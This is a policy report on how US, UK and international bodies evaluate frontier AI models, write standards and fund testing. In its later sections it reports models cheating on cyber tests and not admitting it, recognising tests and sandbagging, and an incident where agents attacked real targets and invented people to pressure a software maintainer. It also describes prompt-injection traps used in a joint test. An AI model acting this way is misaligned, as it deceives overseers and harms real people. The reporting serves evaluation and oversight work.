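If *p*, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is 10%, a single attempt will fail nine times out of ten, and a tester might conclude that the model lacks the ability. Ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. An attacker who can make 30 attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter most when failure carries little risk for the attacker, as when nobody is watching the network.

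Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting the instructions until the model passes, they may fit the set-up to those particular questions. NAAIMES asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

Testing a model takes skilled people. The think tank IFP describes testers reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

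### Comparing the score with people and earlier models

A score of 44% means little by itself, but it can be compared with human effort. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so a model that finishes it has done work that would take a skilled person two or three days. That estimate does not come from timing a group of experts.

The US center mostly compares models with one another. It borrows a statistical method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same table of results. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ, the chance of success is

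p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center then scores ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, the method predicts that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about once in 15 attempts.

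A single scale makes it easy to say how many months one model is behind another. But it treats ability as one quantity, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at cyberattacks gets a middling score that doesn't reflect its ability in either.

Chance also affects test results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's guidance on statistics separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on similar questions. Policymakers usually want to know the second, because attackers will not limit themselves to the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Estimates of it are also less certain, because the choice of questions adds random variation.

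### What the developer and the public learn

After testing a model under an agreement, staff give their findings to the developer, which can then fix weaknesses. The developer publishes some of these findings in its system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release. Transformer observed that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none that the US center had found. The center may have found less, or it may have reported in confidence without public credit, and the cards don't show which.

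Testers also have their own reasons to withhold some information. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous test questions and details of how to defeat safeguards. Publishing the questions could help an attacker and would also allow future models to be trained on them.

UK AISI publishes summaries of its cyber tests on leading American models. Since 2025 the US center has published mostly on Chinese models, apart from a halt in publication that the administration imposed in June 2026. Open-weight models are easier to write about because no developer has shared them with the center in confidence.

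### Published results on Chinese models

The center published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It used nine tests in five subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. A selection of the scores shows why the two estimates differ.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
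|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
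| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Capture-the-flag challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the first four tests and was far behind on the last three, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. Two of those three use private questions, so DeepSeek may have trained, perhaps unintentionally, on material close to the public tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Some of the public tests are also too easy to separate the two models.

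The center committed to its tests before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked ones on which a Chinese model would do badly. However, the eight-month gap depends on weighting the five subjects equally, and the gap on science questions alone is much smaller. The center also reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

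The assessment of GLM-5.2 followed in July. The center judged the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cyber abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. But the best American models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, while Mythos Preview reached 57%.

The results of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

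However, Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. That single success may matter more to a policymaker than the averages, because it shows that a model whose weights Moonshot planned to release within days could take over a small, poorly defended company network if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial access.

### Published results on the strongest American models

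AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of trends in its test results. The abilities it tracks have advanced quickly since then. In 2026, the institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

The April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly models are improving. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step test The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

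Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute interpreted this result cautiously because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached that equipment. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could attack machinery.

A month later, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten and The Last Ones in six (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The earlier version had failed to solve Cooling Tower and had solved The Last Ones three times. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that the improvement on The Last Ones reflects a better model rather than luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because one genuine success is enough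 to show that a model can do something. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to complete one of the ranges, and by July four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones.

These results are limited because the ranges have no security staff defending them and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defences, partly because the undefended ones will soon be too easy.

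### Testing the safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get harmful help from the version of a model that the public receives. Testers send requests that the model should refuse, record how often it complies, and repeat the test using known methods of getting around refusals. They also assess how useful the answers are, since a model may appear to comply but offer nothing of value.

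The wording of a request can change whether a model refuses it. In the US center's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

Tests of an open-weight model's safeguards show only how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting it. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove the safeguards, so even safeguards that score well offer little protection against a capable attacker. The developer of a closed model can keep improving its filters, and a government tester's report is more likely to lead to a fix.

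### Help from outside

Government testers rely on others to build some of their tools. Scale AI, a company that sells testing and evaluation tools, released the DualChem benchmark on 28 October 2026. It is the first product of a February 2025 research agreement with the US center. The government chose the benchmark's subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

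DualChem is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Experts selected the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best reached about 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use.

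That last finding is useful for designing safeguards because it suggests that teaching a model to recognise danger won't be enough. The accuracy figures are harder to use. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study uplift for novices, which accuracy on written questions doesn't measure directly. To do so, testers would need to compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search.

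Scale keeps the DualChem questions private so that models can't learn them. NIST has taken a similar approach with the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it unveiled in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. A public agency that holds its own test data depends less on companies that sell tests, but it has to keep renewing the data itself.

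The center can turn to other parts of government, such as the Energy Department, for weapons expertise, and the National Security Agency has classified benchmarks. The center is also working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, under another agreement.

### Joint tests by the international network

The United Kingdom coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have tested models together three times. All ten members except the United States took part in the third exercise, which dealt with AI agents. The UK led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

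*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore-led part worked. The team adapted 156 tasks, most from public tests, and the members translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. Singapore ran two models on every task. Human reviewers from the participating institutes then marked what the agents had done, and two further models marked the same work independently.

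One agent behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. The institutes' previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, had produced much higher rates of acceptable behaviour. But the agents' results reflect competence as well as safety. In some innocent tasks, an agent that failed because it couldn't operate its tools got the same mark as one that leaked a password, and the agents often failed to carry out innocent tasks.

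The models did slightly better in English overall, but only because of one of the two models, and no language was consistently safer across the different risks. Much of the variation may have come from the testing itself. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which stopped the tool from working. Reviewers disagreed about whether certain tasks, such as sending personal data to a doctor, were harmful. The team tested each model only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

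The two model markers' results also differed from the human reviewers', on 15% to 36% of tasks for one model and 23% to 41% for the other. They differed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than people, but were stricter in Mandarin. If two countries tested the same model on the same tasks, the one using automatic marking could therefore report a better safety result than the one using human reviewers.

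Singapore ran the main tests centrally, so the exercise compared languages and reviewers but could not show whether two institutes working separately would get the same result. The British and American work on GLM-5.2 is better evidence on that question. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's finding, from 70 narrow cyber tests, that the model came closest to Claude Opus 4.6. The US center matched GLM-5.2 to the same model using a different selection of tests. This agreement is encouraging, but the two bodies work closely together and share software. The center runs its agent tests on Inspect, a framework that UK AISI wrote and made freely available.

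### What it would take to accept one another's results

If governments recognised one another's evaluations, a developer could take one thorough test instead of ten, and small institutes could focus on local languages and uses. The network has not set up such a scheme. Its guide to good practice is a first step, but it covers only automated tests of models and leaves out safeguard tests, most questions specific to agents, studies of human uplift, and the interpretation of results. Those are largely the areas where governments would most want to rely on one another. Members have agreed to work on agents next.

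Recognition would require institutes to score tests in the same way and to report how much effort they put into them. NAAIMES says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hold back another. That is sensible, but it means two institutes could both follow the guide and still get different scores.

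UK AISI sets budgets in tokens, while the US center uses "weighted tokens", which count every token the model writes, 23% of the new tokens it reads, and a further 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which one million were new, would use 930,000 weighted tokens, just within the center's limit of one million for capture-the-flag tasks. Someone who compared that limit directly with UK AISI's 50 million tokens for its harder challenges would badly misjudge the difference in effort.

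Closely related tests already produce slightly different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in the US center's test in early July and 24% in the joint assessment later that month. The difference would hardly matter in a research paper, but if a law set a threshold of, say, 22%, whether the rule applied would depend on which test was used.

Access to models would be harder to settle. A developer may give one government a version of its model without filters but refuse it to another, which would have to trust a result it could not reproduce. Institutes would also need to inspect at least a sample of one another's secret test questions without letting them leak. A group of close allies could probably manage that, but it would be much harder for a network meant to include every country with a testing body.

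### What the tests cannot show

In July 2026, UK AISI looked for cheating in its cyber evaluations and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. Cheating means breaking the rules of a task or going outside its scope to reach the goal, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute used another AI model to detect the cheating and regards its figures as minimums.

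Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, whereas weak elicitation makes it look less capable, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. When asked, models did not reliably report that they had cheated, and they often wrote nothing about it in their chain of thought. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published scores. A tester with only a few days before a release may not have time for this review.

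A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of its human operators. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently elsewhere, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

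A model may also behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, so testers can't assume they are seeing its best behaviour. In the network's exercise, some agents carried out harmful tasks while saying that such behaviour would be wrong in the real world. If they took the tasks for a simulation, the test may have made them look more dangerous than they would be in practice.

An incident in July 2026 showed how serious this uncertainty is. UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's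 maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times, so about one run in five went wrong. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because customers don't get the model in that form and some of the tasks were faulty. In a number of runs, their instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it had everything it needed and still broke the rules. Investigators could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. The incident is mainly a warning about how to run tests if the agent thought they were fictional, but it is evidence about the model itself if the agent knew they were real.

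UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. It has also moved some of this work into simulation, and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. Simulations protect the public, but testers must make the fake internet convincing enough that a capable model treats it as real.

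## How voluntary standards are written and come to bind

A company can ignore a NIST guideline without breaking the law, but it may have to follow one if a government buyer, state legislature, insurer or court adopts NIST's text. In the European Union, the AI Act gives certain standards legal weight, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's main duties, largely because those standards were late.

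### How NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress requested in its defense act for fiscal year 2021. NIST began in late July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice asking outsiders what the framework should cover, and later extended the deadline for replies to 15 September. A workshop followed in October. In December NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), which outlined the plan and gave early 2023 as the target for a final version. Publishing a concept paper lets people object to the general approach before anyone has spent months drafting.

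The first full draft came out on 17 March 2022, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST held a second workshop at the end of that month and took written comments until 29 April. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* reports that in the longer second draft, NIST clarified the outcomes it wanted organizations to achieve, added a section on who should use the framework, and explained how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

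NIST released the final version on 26 January 2023, 18 months after the request for information. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT two months earlier. NIST's supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did not appear until July 2024.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four headings, which are govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications would make someone responsible for the system, work out who could be wrongly refused, measure how often that happened, and decide whether to fix the system, limit it or drop it. The framework is easy to adopt but hard to enforce because NIST sets no maximum error rate, so two banks could both follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

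NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes the process as "consensus-driven", but nobody outside the agency votes on the text. NIST staff, who answer to the Commerce Secretary, read the comments and decide what to change. The agency had expected to revise the framework once organizations had used it for several years. Then, in July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A notice that NIST added to the framework's online copy mentions that instruction, and in August 2026 the agency still described the revision as in progress. NIST has meanwhile started work on a supplement for operators of critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

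### The guidance on misuse and on testing

NIST has had more difficulty with its guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, which advises developers on how to stop people from using their most capable models to cause deliberate harm, for example by building weapons. The US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of this work.

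Outsiders affected the text. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, argued that nobody yet knew how to measure some of the risks, and asked the institute to label practices as "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. Comments on that draft closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the consultation on the *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* as being processed. A developer can use the draft as a checklist, but it is a weak basis for a law or a contract while its status is uncertain.

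The center has since concentrated on how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It draws on the center's experience testing frontier models with American developers, so the center's testing and standards work inform each other. In its July 2026 guide, the international network of evaluation bodies, NAAIMES, refers readers to AI 800-2, then still a draft, for advice on testing agents.

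The newest text in the group is the draft guide to measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November. NIST took about ten months to get the framework from first draft to final text. At that pace, the final version of the guide would appear in September 2027.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

AI agents raise practical questions that few existing standards were written to answer. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know which agent it is, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. The center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to work on such questions with NIST's information technology laboratory and the National Science Foundation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines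 of work: support for industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity.

According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST plans to hold technical meetings, look for gaps and produce voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". International bodies or groups of companies, rather than NIST, would then write and agree on the final standards.

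The work on identity has moved furthest. In a concept paper of 5 February, NIST asked what new problems agents create and how to limit prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working solutions. By 27 October the agency had published principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

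On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft defines terms and sorts attacks by method and by the attacker's goals and knowledge. Shared definitions matter because two companies that mean different things by "prompt injection" can't usefully compare their defences. NIST intends the vocabulary to inform later standards.

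NIST is also preparing guidance on what to do when an AI agent goes wrong. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May, and the agency published the findings nearly six months later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of its general cybersecurity incident guidelines among the next steps. Agencies can move faster when they keep their advice brief. In October, NIST joined the government's cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

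As of early December 2026, the initiative has produced principles, definitions and short advice. Agent developers who want a detailed specification to follow still have to look mainly to industry.

### Four ways a voluntary text gains force

The US government can make a voluntary guideline binding on contractors by writing it into their contracts, as it has done in cybersecurity. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists measures for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, and the Defense Department gave contractors that handle such information until the end of 2017 to implement them. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued for defrauding the government. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defense and NASA contracts.

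The same thing could happen with AI standards. A 1995 law directs federal agencies to use consensus standards from outside bodies, where practical, instead of inventing their own. An industry standard for AI agents could therefore enter government contracts without a new act of Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part in NIST's agent consultations before the resulting standards influence procurement and supervision. That influence is a forecast, but a reasonable one given the cybersecurity precedent.

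State legislatures can go further by referring to voluntary standards and frameworks in statutes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they have incorporated national and international standards into it.

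The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's supplement. If NIST revised the supplement, the conditions for the defence would change without a vote in Texas. That keeps the law up to date but also gives whoever controls NIST some influence over what Texas companies must do to qualify for the defence.

Private contracts can be just as demanding as public ones. Shops that accept payment cards have to follow a security standard, PCI DSS, because their agreements with banks and card networks require it. A shop that doesn't may have to pay penalties or stop taking cards. Insurers are beginning to do the same for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, which draws partly on NIST's framework. An insurer has good reason to check the audit carefully, because it pays when an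 agent causes a loss. But there have been so few claims that it can't yet know which precautions reduce losses.

Courts are the least predictable route. When a judge or jury must decide after an accident whether a company took reasonable care, American courts often allow voluntary safety standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The writers of a standard can also be liable. In 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, a private body, for not recommending in 1984 a test that could have helped screen out blood infected with HIV. The association's standards were voluntary, but the court noted that blood banks generally followed them.

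Following an industry's usual practice is not a complete defence either. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The owner argued that most tug companies did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that met a standard could likewise be held responsible if experts already knew the standard was out of date.

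Lawyers expect NIST's AI guidance to come up in such cases. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that a profile on AI and cybersecurity, then a preliminary draft, could become a benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people suing companies. A company that ignored the profile might then have to explain why in court, even though NIST had described it as voluntary.

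### The European route

In the European Union, lawmakers decide in advance what effect a standard will have. An EU law sets general requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. National standards institutes send delegates, many of whom work for companies, to draft the text, and the institutes vote on it. If the Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard.

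If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. The company can choose to comply another way, but it then has to show that its method meets those requirements.

The AI Act uses this approach for high-risk AI, which includes software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The Act requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but does not define that level, so a provider needs to know how to measure accuracy, on what data, and what to record. For some biometric systems, applying a harmonised standard also saves money, because the provider can then assess its own product instead of hiring an outside assessor.

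Until these standards exist, companies have to interpret the law's general wording themselves. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. The first of the requested standards, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC also agreed to shorten their procedures. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

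In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than set final dates. The European Parliament and member governments preferred fixed dates. The amendment took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

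The Commission justified the delay mainly by pointing to late standards, though some member states had also been slow to appoint enforcement authorities, and companies were pressing for lighter regulation generally. If a standards body fails to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. Doing so would have kept the work in public hands, but the Commission would have needed technical staff to do it quickly.

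Fixed dates were probably the better choice, because under the original proposal, companies that wanted to delay their duties could have gained from slow progress in a committee where their own employees sat. Different rules apply to general-purpose models, whose developers can rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards are available.

### Who writes the standards, and how quickly

The most serious criticism of both systems is that the companies subject to a standard have too much influence over it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Taking part means years of meetings and technical drafting, which a large company can pay an engineer to do, but a charity concerned about discrimination may have nobody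 to send.

Many of the choices made in writing standards are political. A committee that decides how to test hiring software for bias also influences how much unequal treatment the law allows in practice. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the AI Act's real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, where elected politicians have little control. Members of the public have often had to pay to read the finished standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to four harmonised standards for toys, because such standards form part of EU law.

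NIST's process is more open in some respects. Its guidelines are free, and anyone can comment without joining a committee. Researchers commented on AI 800-2 in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drawing on their work on whether agents perform reliably, and civil rights groups commented in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). But commenting does not guarantee influence. NIST published the comments on its risk framework, so outsiders could compare them with the next draft, but it said it did not plan to publish those on AI 800-2. That makes it much harder to check whether the final text favours the companies whose models the center tests.

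Companies need to be involved because their engineers know which tests are feasible, and because a voluntary standard that no developer will use achieves little. The better remedies are to pay independent experts and public-interest groups to take part, and to publish the comments and the reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

The other common complaint is that standards are too slow to keep up with the technology. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a widely used method of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The version of 28 July 2026 broke with the earlier design, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. If NIST had written the old design into a detailed standard when it launched its agent initiative in February, the standard would have been out of date within six months. Principles such as "record who authorised an agent's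 action" would still have applied.

Defenders of voluntary standards reply that technical detail written into law goes out of date even faster because it is harder to correct. Legally binding American vehicle safety rules specified headlight beams so precisely that they ruled out headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. Toyota asked for a change in 2013, but regulators did not allow the technology until 2022, long after drivers in Europe had begun to use it. The AI Act has had similar trouble. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. Even moving the dates for high-risk systems took about eight months.

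The reply is persuasive about methods of measurement, which change constantly, but less so about how much risk society should accept, which changes more slowly and is a question for elected politicians. A legislature could, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and leave a technical body to define and update the test. Several American bills would make safety standards binding, and their sponsors will have to divide the work in a similar way. The technical body would then need to update its tests every few months, compared with the 18 months NIST took to develop its risk framework.

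## Budgets, staff and computing power

An evaluation body needs specialists and computers to update its tests every few months, and the US center has little money for either. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, or roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Most of the much larger sums cited in debates about the US center are requests, proposals or estimates.

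### The figures for the US center

| Amount | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Stopgap funding continues at about this rate |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 only |
| $27 million or $28 million | President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not adopted it |
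| Up to $15 million | House committee's plan for fiscal 2027 | Not law |
| $20 million a year | Authorization in H.R. 9363 | Not law |
| $100 million a year | Representative Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |
| $26 million or $84 million a year | A think tank's estimates for a limited and a full center | No legal effect |

President Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The accompanying directions, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the center. Congress set no minimum for the center, so it protected the center's funding less firmly than that of NIST's AI work as a whole.

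The center had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years, models went from failing all of UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges to passing most of them.

The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP) and includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. IFP splits the loan evenly between the two years, which may be only approximate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million for IT modernization from the agency that runs the fund, probably as part of the loan, and no such transfer in 2026.

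For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for much more. IFP puts the request at $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. NIST's budget officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), put it at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*. The difference seems to be inflation. NIST's submission raises its whole AI budget from $56 million to $73 million, with $16.05 million for new work and $0.95 million for rising costs. In their slides, the officials attribute the full $17 million increase to the center.

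The House Appropriations Committee (2026) provided about half of that, up to $15 million, and told NIST to spend part of it on a grant program for AI chip security and ways to verify where chips are. Depending on the size of the grants, the center could end up with little more for testing than it has now. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

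The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft only on 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Its bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate figure for the center.

Congress has not settled the 2027 appropriation. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A House proposal, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so the center could be almost halfway through the fiscal year before it learns whether it can expand.

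The committee that wrote H.R. 9363 is more generous than the appropriators, but it can't provide money. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked for more money for it, according to ABC News.

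### What a fully funded center would cost

IFP published the most detailed public estimate in May 2026. It went through the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Secretary Lutnick had given the center, and estimated how many people each would need. The full version of the center costs $84 million a year, and the four main areas of work account for $52 million of that:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
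- $13.7 million to monitor the progress of AI and run evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, take part in international standards work and coordinate with industry
- $3.5 million to bring AI researchers into government, for instance through direct hiring and hackathons

The other $32 million pays for managers and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

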